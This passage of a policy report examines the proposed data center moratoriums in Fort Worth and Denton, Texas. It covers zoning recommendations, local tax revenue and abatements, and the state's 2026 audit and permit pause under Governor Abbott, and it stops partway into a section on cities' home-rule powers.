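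| Area | Continue current practice | Build on staff proposals | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Water | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Land use and neighborhoods | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Economy | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Opponents of a pause can find support in these numbers. Thirteen of the 19 recommendations continue or build on work the city was already doing or considering. The six new ones call for fact sheets, meters, studies and plans, and none would set a new limit on what a developer may build. The council could have adopted most of the important restrictions in August without a commission or a moratorium.

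They can also argue that the council could pass rules sooner than it could approve a pause. In June, staff planned to take their draft from presentation to final vote in ten weeks. At that pace, the council could pass rules based on the November 10 report by January 19, five weeks before it can vote on a pause. Texas Policy Research, which opposes the moratorium, told the council that clear rules would serve both property owners and their neighbors better. In its earlier article, the group argued that uncertainty is expensive for developers, who may already have committed money to land, engineering and financing.

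Supporters can answer that the staff's recommendations protect nobody until the council adopts them. Fort Worth still has no sound limit for data centers in industrial districts and allows an industrial building 5 feet from the edge of an apartment property. A developer that files the right application now may keep those rules for the life of its project. The five proposals that build on the staff's work include the hardest to finish. The council has to choose a noise standard, define sensitive receptors and decide how much to increase the distance for taller buildings. The zoning changes will probably have to go back to the Zoning Commission, which rejected the last draft.

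The delay has also produced some better proposals. The commission recommended a longer distance than staff had, a clearer ban on evaporation, and a study of low-frequency noise, which the June draft did not mention. Those changes make Elizabeth Beck's preference for rules that were "right over rushed" look more reasonable than it did when Mattie Parker warned about months without stricter rules.

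The report is strong evidence that Fort Worth needs new zoning and noise rules, but weaker evidence that it needs a pause to write them. If the council adopts those rules by February 23, a pause would do little beyond allowing more time for the smaller items. Otherwise, a pause would keep new applicants from locking in the current standards while the council finishes. The state may change the law in its 2027 session, and McEachern warned the Zoning Commission in July that the city might then have to revisit its rules.

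### What Denton plans to change

Denton's main proposal in August was to require every data center to get a specific use permit, which requires a council vote. The draft code amendments also covered location, cooling and water.

The code already covers closed-loop cooling, so the main tasks left for the 90 days are to write the technical standards and study requirements that Charlie Rosendahl told the council were missing. DME also needs a process for reviewing power requests, though that may belong in the utility's own rules instead of the development code.

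The two cities now have similar cooling rules but different ways of controlling projects. A specific use permit lets Denton's council consider each site's power supply, neighbors and design, and refuse a project that does not fit. Residents also get a hearing. But a developer can spend money on plans without knowing what the council will accept. Under Fort Worth's proposed standards, developers would know in advance how far back to build and how quiet their data centers must be, but the council would have less discretion over a project on land that already has industrial zoning.

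Fort Worth's proposals are more detailed than Denton's on noise and distance from homes. The changes Denton officials described in August and December did not include a decibel limit or a minimum distance, although the new technical standards could contain both. Denton can go further on electricity because it owns DME. It could, for example, require every applicant, even one whose project is too small for an ERCOT evaluation, to submit a study of its power needs. DME could then check whether its lines could carry several such projects together before any reached the permit stage.

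## What do data centers pay the two cities, and what could a pause cost?

Fort Worth earns money from data centers mainly by taxing their buildings and equipment, while Denton earns it mainly from the electricity they use. If DME, Denton's city-owned electric utility, limits the power it promises to new projects, it will also limit the city's income from them.

### Fort Worth's $83 million

According to McEachern's June presentation, data centers paid Fort Worth $83,018,299 in gross property tax over five years, an average of about $16.6 million a year. In 2024 they paid the same property tax as 8,378 single-family homes of average value. City staff expect that to grow to the equivalent of 22,718 homes by 2030.

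The presentation did not give either year's revenue in dollars. If 2024 revenue matched the five-year average, each home in the comparison would pay the city about $1,980 a year, and projected 2030 revenue would be about $45 million. Both amounts are rough, and 2024 revenue may have been higher.

The City of Fort Worth says the projection is based on "known in progress development." McEachern used a similar label in June for both the site under construction and the sites developers had only proposed. The projection may therefore include taxes from data centers that never get built.

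"Gross" most likely means Fort Worth has not subtracted the taxes it gave up or paid back to attract the projects. In a 2026 presentation about an unrelated company, the city defined "net new taxes" as what it receives after deducting grants and abated taxes. It has not published a net figure for the $83 million.

Good Jobs First's *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry* lists a $146.7 million property tax abatement from 2015 for Facebook, now Meta, which planned to invest $1 billion in its Fort Worth data center and create 100 jobs. Several local agencies granted the abatement, so the city's share was smaller.

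Even a net figure would leave out the cost of city services. McEachern listed a "minimal impact to City services and infrastructure" among the advantages of data centers. That is plausible, because the people in 8,378 homes need police, parks and libraries, while a data center that pays the same tax may employ a few dozen people. But the city has not put a dollar figure on the services data centers use, including the staff time it now spends regulating them.

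Fort Worth also has a reason to want more commercial property of any kind. According to McEachern's presentation, homes make up 63 percent of its tax base and commercial property the other 37 percent.

### What Edged asked for

A tax abatement exempts some or all of a project's new value from property tax for up to ten years. Fort Worth negotiates each abatement separately, and the council must approve it, according to the city's *Economic Development Transparency* page.

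Edged asked for an abatement of half its tax on business personal property, which for a data center is mostly servers and other equipment. In return, it would have had to invest at least $1.1 billion and create 50 jobs with an average salary of $73,000. The company would still have paid full tax on its land and buildings.

The Fort Worth Star-Telegram (*City considers tax break deal for $1B data center*), KERA News and The Real Deal each reported a different set of estimates for the ten years.

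| Estimate | Tax the city would give up | Revenue to the city |
|---|---|---|
| Star-Telegram | $18.2 million | $49.3 million |
| KERA News | $16 million | $47 million |
| The Real Deal | $18.2 million | $34.9 million |

The first two are consistent if the city lowered its estimate of the equipment's value. A lower value would reduce both columns equally, because the abatement would split the equipment tax evenly, and the columns do fall by almost the same amount.

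The Real Deal's lower revenue figure may be the same revenue expressed in present value, which discounts future payments because a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar now. In 2025 the city's estimate for another data center fell by 28 percent when staff converted it to present value. The same percentage cut would reduce $49.3 million to about $35.4 million.

By the Star-Telegram's figures, Edged's project would have generated a total of $67.5 million, of which the city would have given up 27 percent. Edged has withdrawn its request, so the city should collect the full amount if the company builds the same project. But no agreement would require the company to create the 50 jobs.

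Crain told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that every incentive should meet a "but-for" test, meaning that the project would not happen without public support. The withdrawal suggests that Edged's project might have failed that test, but this will not be certain until the company either builds without the abatement or gives up.

### A larger tax break for ACS

A year earlier, in April 2025, the council had approved a more generous ten-year agreement with ACS, which planned a data center on 107 acres near Hicks Field Road. The City of Fort Worth's *EPDA Agreement with ACS DC Hicks Field Rd LLC* describes a benefit that starts at 35 percent of the new equipment tax and can rise to 70 percent. Staff valued the benefit at $46.4 million and expected the city to keep $57.9 million, so the city would give up about 44 percent of the total.

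The Real Deal (2025) reported that city officials expected the tax breaks to pay for themselves in just over three years. In the presentation, that period begins when the ten-year agreement ends, so the city would recover the cost in the fourteenth year.

McEachern's June draft would have made such deals harder to get by requiring an initial investment of at least $500 million, evidence that the company was considering other viable sites, and a minimum equipment value throughout the agreement. The minimum value matters because servers lose value quickly, and a company that does not replace them pays less tax each year.

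The draft also capped incentives at 50 percent of tax revenue. ACS's agreement would exceed that cap if the city counted only equipment tax, but not if it counted all the project's taxes. The draft would have required an identified end user, and ACS had not disclosed who would use its data center. The council has not adopted these changes.

### Few guaranteed jobs

Data centers promise few permanent jobs for the size of the investment. *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers* (Cobler and Keemahill, 2026) found 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centers across Texas. Together, the agreements guaranteed 465 jobs, and about half had no job requirement.

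| Agreement | Local tax forgone | Jobs promised or required | Tax forgone per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2015 | $146.7 million | 100 | $1.47 million |
| ACS, 2025 | $46.4 million | 37 | $1.25 million |
| Edged, 2026 (withdrawn) | $18.2 million | 50 | $364,000 |
| Texas, 53 agreements | More than $1 billion | 465 | More than $2.1 million |

The statewide figure overstates the actual cost per job, because data centers without a job requirement also employ people. Facebook's figure includes tax from several local governments, so it is not directly comparable with the city's deals for ACS and Edged. Still, none of these agreements looks like good value if the main purpose is jobs. The stronger argument for them is the tax that remains after the deduction, provided the company would otherwise have built elsewhere.

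Black Mountain forecasts much larger benefits from its campus, which it has not yet built. Bennett, the company's chief executive, has said the campus will bring Fort Worth and Tarrant County about $30 million a year in taxes and create hundreds of full-time jobs with average pay above $75,000, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

### Denton is paid mostly for power

On August 4, Denton's staff gave the council a breakdown of the city's income from data centers. The amounts, as KERA News reported them, add up to about $12 million:

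| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Franchise fees tied to electricity use | More than $8.8 million | 73% |
| Land leases | More than $2 million | 17% |
| Property tax | About $780,000 | 6% |
| Sales tax | About $475,000 | 4% |

Staff also said data centers had paid more than $3.1 million in property taxes to the city, the county and the Denton school district combined. The $780,000 is probably the city's share of that total.

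KERA News does not say what period the figures cover. They are probably totals since Core Scientific arrived in 2021, rather than one year's income. QumulusAI pays about $20,000 a year for four acres, or $5,000 an acre. At that rate, Core Scientific's 79 acres would bring in about $395,000 a year, and reaching $2 million would take about five years. It would have taken longer with the much smaller area Core Scientific leased until late 2024. But Core Scientific may pay more per acre, so the period remains uncertain.

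A franchise fee is what a utility pays a city to use its streets and other public land. Utilities normally recover the fee through their customers' bills. Denton's fee revenue rises with electricity use, so the city earns more when data centers draw more power, but that demand has also helped fill its transmission lines.

QumulusAI's power use is forecast to bring in far more money than its land rent. Community Impact lists $4.8 million in franchise fees for the city and $2.5 million in net income for DME over five years. Ten years of rent would total $200,000.

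If the $4.8 million covers the ten years of the lease, a 20 MW data center would pay about $480,000 a year in franchise fees. At the same rate, Core Scientific would pay about $9.4 million a year at its full 391 MW. Denton would lose part of that while the transmission shortage keeps the company below 391 MW.

### Core Scientific's forecasts and the results so far

When the council approved Core Scientific's expansion in November 2024, the city expected property tax to become far more important. Voice of Denton's *Denton Approves Core Scientific Agreement for Major Infrastructure Investment* reports a forecast of $194 million for the city in the ten years after completion, which was due in 2027. All local taxing bodies together would receive more than $430 million. The company did not ask Denton for tax incentives, but it was seeking some from the state.

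The forecast averages $19.4 million a year, about 25 times the property tax the city had reported by August 2026. The ten years it covers have not begun, so this gap does not show that the forecast has failed. Staff expect servers and other taxable equipment to "become a major new revenue source" in the 2026–27 fiscal year, which will first test the forecast.

If the forecast is right, Denton will depend less on franchise fees. An average of $19.4 million in property tax would be about twice the $9.4 million estimated above for Core Scientific's fees at full power. But much of the tax would probably come from equipment, so the amount would depend on how often the company or its customers replaced their servers.

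The city also expected about 300 full-time jobs at the site and more than 200 other positions. The August figures that KERA News reported covered only money, so they do not show how many of those jobs exist. Construction workers at a site nearing full buildout would not count toward the 300 permanent jobs.

Other local governments in the region are unsure about the revenue too. The North Central Texas Council of Governments (NCTCOG), a regional planning body, surveyed 31 cities and counties. Twenty-two percent agreed that data centers bring meaningful long-term tax revenue, and 56 percent were neutral, according to NCTCOG's *North Texas Data Center Growth Outpacing Local Infrastructure and Policy Readiness*.

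### What Fort Worth's commission recommended

The DCIC made four economic recommendations in November, and all of them continue what the city already does:

1. Keep the existing requirements for information about projects, and add a standard set of questions for data centers.
2. Judge incentives by direct, verifiable measures, and separate these from wider effects that come from economic models.
3. Keep reviewing the cost of incentives strictly, and be more open about the net result and the but-for analysis.
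4. Keep using performance conditions the city can enforce, and consider a project's long-term risks.

The second would help council members tell jobs at a data center from jobs a model predicts at restaurants and suppliers. The third addresses the main weakness in the $83 million figure. If the city published the taxes it gave up beside the taxes it collected, residents could see what data centers contribute after incentives.

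The fourth recommendation matters because a ten-year forecast assumes the company will still be there and keep buying equipment, and Core Scientific has already been through one bankruptcy.

The commission set some questions aside because the city has no authority over them. These include projects outside the city limits and the state sales tax exemption, which The Texas Tribune (2026) reported is costing Texas at least $1.3 billion this year. The city's summary also mentions economic questions "beyond current capacity" without listing them. Fort Worth still has no public estimates of its net revenue from data centers, the cost of serving them or the number of permanent jobs they have created. These estimates would help the council judge what a pause might cost.

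### The economic case against a pause

Texas Policy Research argues that uncertainty is costly for developers, who have money tied up in their projects while they wait. The group says a pause, an audit and a delayed grid study can all have much the same effect on a developer who cannot proceed.

More broadly, it objects to holding back demand because of a shortage. It argues that Texas should respond to growth by building more power plants, transmission lines and water supplies, with large new users paying the costs they create. It also warns against telling investors that "the state is full."

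The group also thinks complicated rules favor the largest companies, which can afford to hire lawyers and lobbyists and hold land for years. Smaller competitors may run out of money first. A pause also gives an advantage to any developer, large or small, whose project is already exempt, because new rivals have to wait.

McEachern's warning about sites just outside Fort Worth is a local version of the argument. If a pause pushed a project across the city limits, residents could still face its noise and its demand for power and water, while the city lost the property tax and most of its control over the project.

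### The supporters' reply

Supporters of stricter rules do not accept revenue as the main measure of a data center's value. Deborah Peoples told the council in March that it should handle data centers in the "most profitable way for the citizens," and explained that she meant benefits to residents, not revenue. Morgan Ford, a Fort Worth resident, said at the same meeting that builders were gaining more from tax exemptions than anyone had predicted, according to KERA News.

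Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that wants an immediate statewide moratorium, told a Texas House committee in August that the state should end its sales tax exemption and end or limit local tax breaks. Texas Policy Research opposes a moratorium but also wants data center subsidies to end. Either group could cite Edged's withdrawal as evidence that a developer may not need the money.

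The supporters' best economic argument is that a short delay costs little. If a project like Edged's would pay the city $67.5 million over ten years, delaying it for the full 180 days would postpone about $3.4 million in tax. The city could still collect most of that later if the project went ahead.

Losing a project altogether would cost the city more than delaying it. Even a one-in-twenty chance of losing $67.5 million amounts to an average loss of about $3.4 million, the same as the loss from a six-month delay. The cost of a pause therefore depends mainly on whether developers would leave, which is hard to predict. A developer with a suitable site and a grid connection has good reason to wait six months, but one that has not yet bought land can easily choose another city.

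Denton has less to lose in the short term, because no data center requests were pending in August and its transmission lines have little room for large new projects. Delaying another project the size of QumulusAI by six months would postpone roughly $240,000 in franchise fees and $250,000 in DME's net income, plus some property tax. Larger projects would have to wait for the transmission upgrades even without the pause.

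### Has either city lost a project?

The cities' public statements and local news coverage of the votes don't mention any project that was delayed, moved or cancelled because of the moratorium efforts. Denton's pause is only days old, and Fort Worth's has not begun. Companies also rarely announce that they considered one city and chose another, so some losses might never become public.

All the known setbacks began before the July call for a moratorium. Black Mountain's request for 80 more acres had already stalled, and its main site plan won approval in August despite the delays. Edged has given up its tax break but has not announced that it is dropping the project.

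Even if a developer leaves Fort Worth in the next few months, it may be hard to tell why. ERCOT has postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of large power users that want to connect to the state grid. Under Fort Worth's application rule, most new applicants still waiting for state grid approval cannot proceed whether or not the council adopts a pause in February.

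## How do the votes fit with Texas's pro-development politics?

HB 2559, which made city moratoriums slower and harder to adopt, passed the Texas House 127-17 and the Senate 26-5 in 2025. Republicans held 88 House seats and 20 Senate seats, so at least 39 Democrats in the House and six in the Senate must have voted for it. Denton's council adopted its pause 15 months after the law took effect. By then a Republican governor had ordered his own pause and lost his office to a Democrat who promised a longer one.

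### What "pro-development" has meant in law

Texas lawmakers have courted large projects with tax breaks and limited cities' power to stop them. The main tax break for data centers, which dates from 2013, exempts qualifying centers from the state's 6.25 percent sales tax, but not from local sales taxes, on servers, cooling equipment, electricity and other purchases. A company that buys $1 billion worth of servers saves $62.5 million, and it saves again if it replaces them while the exemption lasts. To qualify, a data center needs at least 100,000 square feet, an investment of $200 million within five years, and 20 new jobs.

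The exemption cost little when the industry was small. The law firm DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026) puts its cost at $14.6 million for the 2014–15 two-year budget and a projected $3.3 billion for 2028–29, more than 200 times as much.

The Legislature has overridden Denton before. In November 2014 the city's voters banned hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas, within city limits. Six months later the Legislature responded with HB 40, which took most regulation of drilling away from cities, and Denton's council repealed the ban in June 2015. A 2023 law, HB 2127, restricts city rules in several other fields. In the same session as HB 2559, lawmakers also required the largest cities to allow apartments on most land zoned for offices, shops or warehouses. Each time, lawmakers put an owner's wish to build ahead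 of a city's possible objections, and supporters of HB 2559 likewise presented it as a matter of fairness to developers.

But in 2025 the Legislature also passed Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which put conditions on new electricity users of 75 MW or more, including data centers. A developer must pay at least $100,000 for the first study of its grid connection, prove that it controls the site, and disclose any similar request it has made elsewhere in Texas. Developers often ask several utilities for power while planning to build only once, so without that disclosure planners cannot easily tell how much demand is real.

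SB 6 also requires large users to tell ERCOT about their backup generators. Those that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility cut their power when the grid runs short. The law firm Troutman lists both the disclosure and possible power cuts among data centers' obligations.

SB 6 and HB 2559 are fairly consistent with each other. SB 6 tightened the state's control over who may join the grid, and HB 2559 weakened cities' power to delay construction. Texas was pro-development in the sense that it kept cities from obstructing projects, but the state could still impose strict rules of its own.

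### Abbott's letters

Governor Greg Abbott called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" in November 2025, when Google's chief executive came to the state to announce a $40 billion investment (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). Seven months later, Abbott began writing to his regulators about the industry's costs.

In his letter of June 10, 2026, he told the PUC and ERCOT to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need, so that none of the cost would reach household bills. Households can pay part of it because Texas spreads the cost of high-voltage lines across the whole grid. A large customer's share depends on how much power it draws at the moment of highest demand in each of four summer months. If a data center cuts its use at those four moments, it pays less toward lines it uses all year, and other customers pay more.

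The regulators replied on July 17. They had begun requiring data centers to contribute toward lower residential bills and had set up a new screening process for connections, according to DLA Piper. PUC chair Thomas Gleeson told Abbott that more comprehensive regulation of the industry would need new legislation, Troutman reported.

On August 3, Abbott ordered the PUC and ERCOT to audit the data centers seeking connections before any of them could move forward. The same day, ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of large power users.

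| Date | State action |
|---|---|
| June 10, 2026 | Abbott tells regulators to shield households from data centers' grid costs |
| July 17 | PUC chair replies that broader regulation needs new laws |
| August 3 | Abbott orders the audit; ERCOT postpones Batch Zero |
| September | Abbott tells the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers |
| November 3 | Gina Hinojosa defeats Abbott |
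| November 16 | The agency resumes issuing permits |
| January 12, 2027 | Legislature convenes |
| January 19 | Hinojosa takes office |

Council members in both cities had proposed moratoriums before the governor ordered his audit, so the cities were not simply following him. In Denton, the order gave opponents a reason to wait.

Abbott had electoral reasons to act. Webb (2026) reported in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that a Fox News poll published the week before had him only one point ahead, and that he had lost support over data centers and new transmission lines in rural areas. Landon Lill, an energy lawyer at Baker Botts, told Webb that the "cynical view" was that officials were slowing the industry slightly to win reelection.

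### What the audit asks

Each project has to answer questions in five areas:

- what tax breaks, grants or other public money it receives or expects
- how much electricity it will use over a year and at its peak, and whether it will generate any on site
- how much water it will use, where the water will come from, and how the cooling works
- what it will do for its neighbors about noise, light, setbacks, traffic and emergencies
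- who owns or controls it

State agencies had struggled to get some of these answers. Only 17 percent of data centers responded to a Texas Water Development Board survey on water use, even though failing to respond can be a misdemeanor. Under 30 percent responded to a voluntary PUC survey, Webb reported. But 93 percent of companies had replied to the audit by November 5, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026), most likely because companies that ignored it risked their connection to the grid.

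Much of the audit was not new. ERCOT had created Batch Zero because more than 1,800 projects had overwhelmed its old method of studying each one separately. Every new approval changes how power flows on the lines, so a study of the next project can be out of date before engineers finish it. Studying projects together lets ERCOT divide the available capacity among them at once.

ERCOT had already planned to check whether Batch Zero's projects were genuine. Its general counsel, Chad Seely, said the governor's letter moved that work "to the front of the line" (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The letter also added standards for the projects to meet. In September ERCOT published a survey on community impact and was checking that large data centers were ready to build (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT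 is asking*).

### Why it was not a ban on construction

Abbott's August order stopped only the queue of pending projects seeking grid connections and did not affect operating data centers, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. ERCOT then told the PUC that it would audit only the 250 to 300 projects eligible for Batch Zero, most of them data centers. Those projects had requested about 200 gigawatts in total, less than half of the 474 gigawatts in Abbott's letter.

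A developer could still buy land, seek zoning and put up buildings. Fort Worth's council approved Black Mountain's site plan 22 days after the order. A company could also plan its own power plant, which would need an air permit from the TCEQ, the state's environmental agency, but might not need a grid connection. In August the TCEQ cleared the way for three air permits for a data center and power plant campus near Amarillo, according to Public Citizen's *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns*.

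Abbott addressed that gap in September by telling the TCEQ to issue no permits for data center projects until they had completed the audits. The agency did not stop entirely. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, described 35 permitting actions that Public Citizen and the research group FracTracker had counted in the weeks after the order. But Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, reported checking the state's air permit database daily and seeing no permits for data center gas plants for almost two months. Both can be right, because "permitting actions" include much more than approvals of new gas plants. The order probably did stop the largest sources of pollution for a while.

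Even a delay could seriously hurt some developers. Applicants to Batch Zero had paid a fee of $50,000 per megawatt, so a 100 MW project had $5 million at stake. One of Lill's clients asked whether it was too late to withdraw and get the money back. Arushi Sharma Frank, an investor, told Webb that the larger projects already had financing and could probably wait. If so, the state's pause favored the companies with the most money, an effect of complicated rules that Texas Policy Research warned about.

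The industry's public response was mild. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said the review could "showcase the good actors" and asked the regulators to move quickly. Public Citizen's Texas director, Adrian Shelley, called the order "another Band-Aid." Neither seemed to think Abbott had stopped the industry.

### Where the audit stands

In August, ERCOT said it expected to finish Governor Abbott's data center audit in December. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that no large data center would get approval to connect before the November election. Officials said the pause in approvals could also influence ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast, according to Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*.

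The TCEQ resumed issuing permits on November 16, 13 days after Abbott lost the election. Within days it had approved 2.9 gigawatts of on-site gas plants for data centers, Thomas found. That is more than seven times Core Scientific's maximum in Denton. One permit lets SpaceX install 35 mobile gas generators.

Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) criticized the agency for restarting without telling the public. The timing somewhat supports Lill's cynical view. According to Focal News, however, the agency said it restarted because ERCOT had finished its audit, which would have met the condition Abbott set in September.

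Even if the audit was finished by mid-November, ERCOT had not published the findings by December 7, when Focal News' *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported that they would come out later that week. Both dates could be right if ERCOT had collected the companies' answers by November but was still writing its conclusions.

ERCOT's Batch Zero study is a separate process, so new environmental permits do not restart it. ERCOT still has to decide which projects belong in the study, work out how much power the lines can carry, and divide that power among the projects. In the summer, it estimated that projects totaling 65 gigawatts were the most likely to be built by 2032, about a seventh of what developers had asked for.

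### Fort Worth's rule depends on ERCOT's calendar

Fort Worth's council adopted its rule requiring proof of state grid approval on August 11, eight days after the state stopped granting that approval to large new projects. For a developer in Batch Zero, the rule therefore works much like a moratorium already in force.

The delay from the audit could last longer than Fort Worth's moratorium. ERCOT had planned to tell Batch Zero projects by spring 2027 how much power they could have. If the audit delays the study by four months, ERCOT will tell them in the summer. The delay could be shorter, since ERCOT would have made some of the same checks anyway. If the council adopts Fort Worth's pause in February and does not extend it, the pause will end on May 24. Some developers may still be unable to apply when the city starts accepting data centers again.

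The pause would matter more to a developer that already has state approval and can apply now. Projects too small for an ERCOT evaluation are a harder case, because city staff may have to decide what counts as proof.

Under the rule, the next governor's decisions could also affect Fort Worth. If Hinojosa's promised moratorium stops grid approvals as well as environmental permits, it will stop most new applications in the city without another council vote.

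### The free-market objection

Texas Policy Research objects that developers now face two barriers, first the state's audit and grid study and then the city's pause. The group would rather have Texas regulate a project's effects, such as noise or water demand, than single out one industry.

Fort Worth's grid rule is easy to criticize on these grounds. The same month Abbott ordered the audit, he announced that SpaceX would build a $16.8 billion chip factory in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. Chip factories also use a lot of power and water, but a company building one in Fort Worth would not need to show grid approval under the data center rule. SB 6 is closer to what Texas Policy Research wants, because it applies to any new user above 75 MW.

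The cities can reply that the two barriers deal with different problems, because ERCOT does not decide how close a data center may be to homes or how loud it may be. The audit includes questions about noise and setbacks but sets no standards, so a company can honestly answer that it plans very little. The state's review therefore cannot replace the rules Fort Worth is missing.

They can also say they are doing what the think tank asks. The DCIC recommended limits on noise, light and water use, all of which are effects, and a pause would give the council time to turn the recommendations into ordinances. This answer is only partly convincing, because the proposed limits would apply only to data centers. Fort Worth exempts every business in its industrial districts from its maximum sound levels, and factory noise can keep a family awake just as server noise can. The council could meet the objection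 by ending the exemption for all of these businesses.

Denton has a better reason to treat data centers separately, because no other industry in the city needs power on the scale of its two data center projects. It could still write its rules for any large power user. Those rules would also cover a big factory, and they would be harder to criticize as hostile to one industry.

### Do the votes break with Texas politics?

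The votes break with the policy of 2025, when large majorities in both parties voted to make it harder for cities to impose moratoriums. But they fit the politics of 2026 much better, because by August most Texans did not want a data center nearby and the state's leading Republicans were trying to respond.

In a University of Texas/Texas Politics Project poll of 1,200 registered voters, conducted between August 5 and 13, 41 percent strongly opposed a data center in their community, 16 percent somewhat opposed one, and 30 percent were in favor, according to Bickerton. Opposition that broad almost certainly includes many Republicans, since Abbott won the previous election by more than 10 points. But the question was about respondents' own communities, and some people who would oppose a data center nearby may be content to have them built elsewhere in Texas.

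Party labels are a poor guide to the council votes. City elections in Texas are officially nonpartisan, but Fort Worth has a conservative reputation and a Republican mayor, Mattie Parker. Denton is a university town with an active left. Yet Fort Worth's council voted unanimously to start the process, a week after Denton's had split 4-3. (The comparison flatters Fort Worth's supporters a little, because its members have not yet had to vote on the pause itself.)

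Parker, the city's most prominent Republican, was arguing about the fastest way to regulate data centers, which also shows how far the debate had moved. In July she objected to the wait for stricter rules. She described the August vote as a legally required first step and did not suggest that the city was turning against growth.

Republicans in state government disagree about data centers. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick has said he is "all in" on AI and cryptocurrency but that the industry must not drive up electric rates, the Star-Telegram reported. On July 31, he and Senator Charles Schwertner asked the PUC to reject $33 billion in extra-high-voltage lines, which could have supplied data centers as well as oil and gas operations. House Speaker Dustin Burrows has spoken more cautiously of balancing property rights and growth with responsible planning. Senator Joan Huffman has filed a bill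 to repeal the sales tax exemption, according to Focal News.

Lobbyists noticed the change early. In *Texas Gov. Abbott Directs Data Center Audit*, Thornton and Warner (2026) wrote that their law firm, Holland & Knight, had told clients in June and July about growing skepticism among "otherwise business-friendly Texas policymakers." The firm has since set up a trade association to represent data centers in Austin, which suggests it expects the skepticism to last.

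Democrats are not united either. At least 45 Democratic legislators voted for HB 2559. In San Antonio, which usually votes Democratic, a proposed moratorium only "squeaks forward," according to a Deceleration headline. Chris Nettles, who signed Fort Worth's call for a pause, had moved to approve more land for Black Mountain nine months earlier.

There is much wider agreement on cutting subsidies than on moratoriums. Hinojosa wants to end subsidies for data centers, and Abbott proposed repealing some of their tax exemptions. Huffman's bill would repeal the sales tax exemption. Even Public Citizen and Texas Policy Research agree on this. If the Legislature changes only one part of the state's approach in 2027, it will most likely be the sales tax exemption.

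Other Texas cities have also moved to restrict data centers. San Antonio worked on new rules and a moratorium at the same time, and Harlingen adopted a 120-day pause in May, before Fort Worth or Denton had voted. Austin, Dallas and Lubbock have also considered restrictions. Lubbock is one of the most reliably Republican cities in Texas and Austin is one of the most Democratic, so concern about data centers is not confined to one party's voters.

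### The governor's race and what Hinojosa has promised

Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative from Austin, defeated Abbott on November 3. She is the first Democrat elected governor since 1990, according to Scripps News' *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026), an Associated Press report. CBS News' *Hinojosa defeats Abbott, makes history as Texas' first Democratic governor in decades* (2026) also reported her victory. Radcliffe's *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream* (2026) reported on election night that she had 56 percent of the vote, though that may have changed as counting continued.

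Data centers alone probably did not decide the race. Bickerton wrote that Hinojosa campaigned heavily on them, but Radcliffe gave more space to schools, the cost of living and immigration enforcement. Calvin Jillson, a political scientist at Southern Methodist University, thought Abbott's main problem was being a prominent Republican. But the result shows that a candidate could win Texas while promising to halt new data centers.

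Hinojosa has promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" that would last until the Legislature passes new protections. In an interview before the election, she said it would apply to "any new permits." The laws she wants would:

- require data center companies to hire licensed union labor
- stop them from using nondisclosure agreements
- make them prove that households will not pay more for electricity or water
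- end all their subsidies
- make their water contracts unenforceable if they threaten a community's supply
- give residents a say in whether and how data centers come to their area

The last of these could reverse the direction of HB 2559 if lawmakers wrote it as a power for cities. Abbott asked companies to describe how they would treat their neighbors, while Hinojosa wants the neighbors to have a say in the decision. Many of the speakers in Fort Worth and Denton asked for the same thing.

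Hinojosa may have trouble imposing the moratorium she promised. Abbott acted by writing to the PUC, ERCOT and the TCEQ, and he had appointed the PUC and TCEQ commissioners. They serve fixed, staggered terms, so Hinojosa will at first be writing to his appointees. They could comply, as they did for him, but a company that lost a permit might ask a court whether a governor's letter was a good enough reason. Permanent rules will need support from the Senate, which Republicans still control.

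Developers have about two months between the return of permits and her inauguration. Thomas reported that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to get permits for very large sites before new regulations arrived. A developer who already holds a permit would probably be exempt from a halt on new ones, much as vested projects are exempt from a city's moratorium.

A state moratorium could stop a gas plant or perhaps a grid connection, but Fort Worth would still need its own rules on noise and on distance from homes. The Legislature convenes on January 12, the day of Fort Worth's second hearing, and its regular session ends on May 31. A law passed in that session cannot take effect before the end of August unless two-thirds of each chamber agrees to put it into effect sooner. By then both cities' pauses will have ended, Denton's by May 30 even with a full extension, and Fort Worth's by August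 22.

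## Could developers or the state undo a city's pause?

In June 2026, Hill County, about 55 miles south of Fort Worth, repealed a one-year pause on data centers eight days after a developer sued. A similar suit would be harder to win against Fort Worth or Denton, because Texas cities have powers over land that counties lack. The Legislature can take those powers away, but it would have to act unusually fast to end either city's pause early.

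News coverage through early December mentions no lawsuit or formal challenge over a pause in either city. This is only weak evidence that the pauses are safe from legal challenge, since Denton's is a few days old and Fort Worth's council has not yet adopted one.

### Why counties are in a weaker position

A Texas city with more than 5,000 residents may adopt a home-rule charter, which lets it govern itself as long as its ordinances do not conflict with state law. Fort Worth and Denton both have one, so they can zone land and pause development unless state law forbids it. Subchapter E sets the conditions for a pause.

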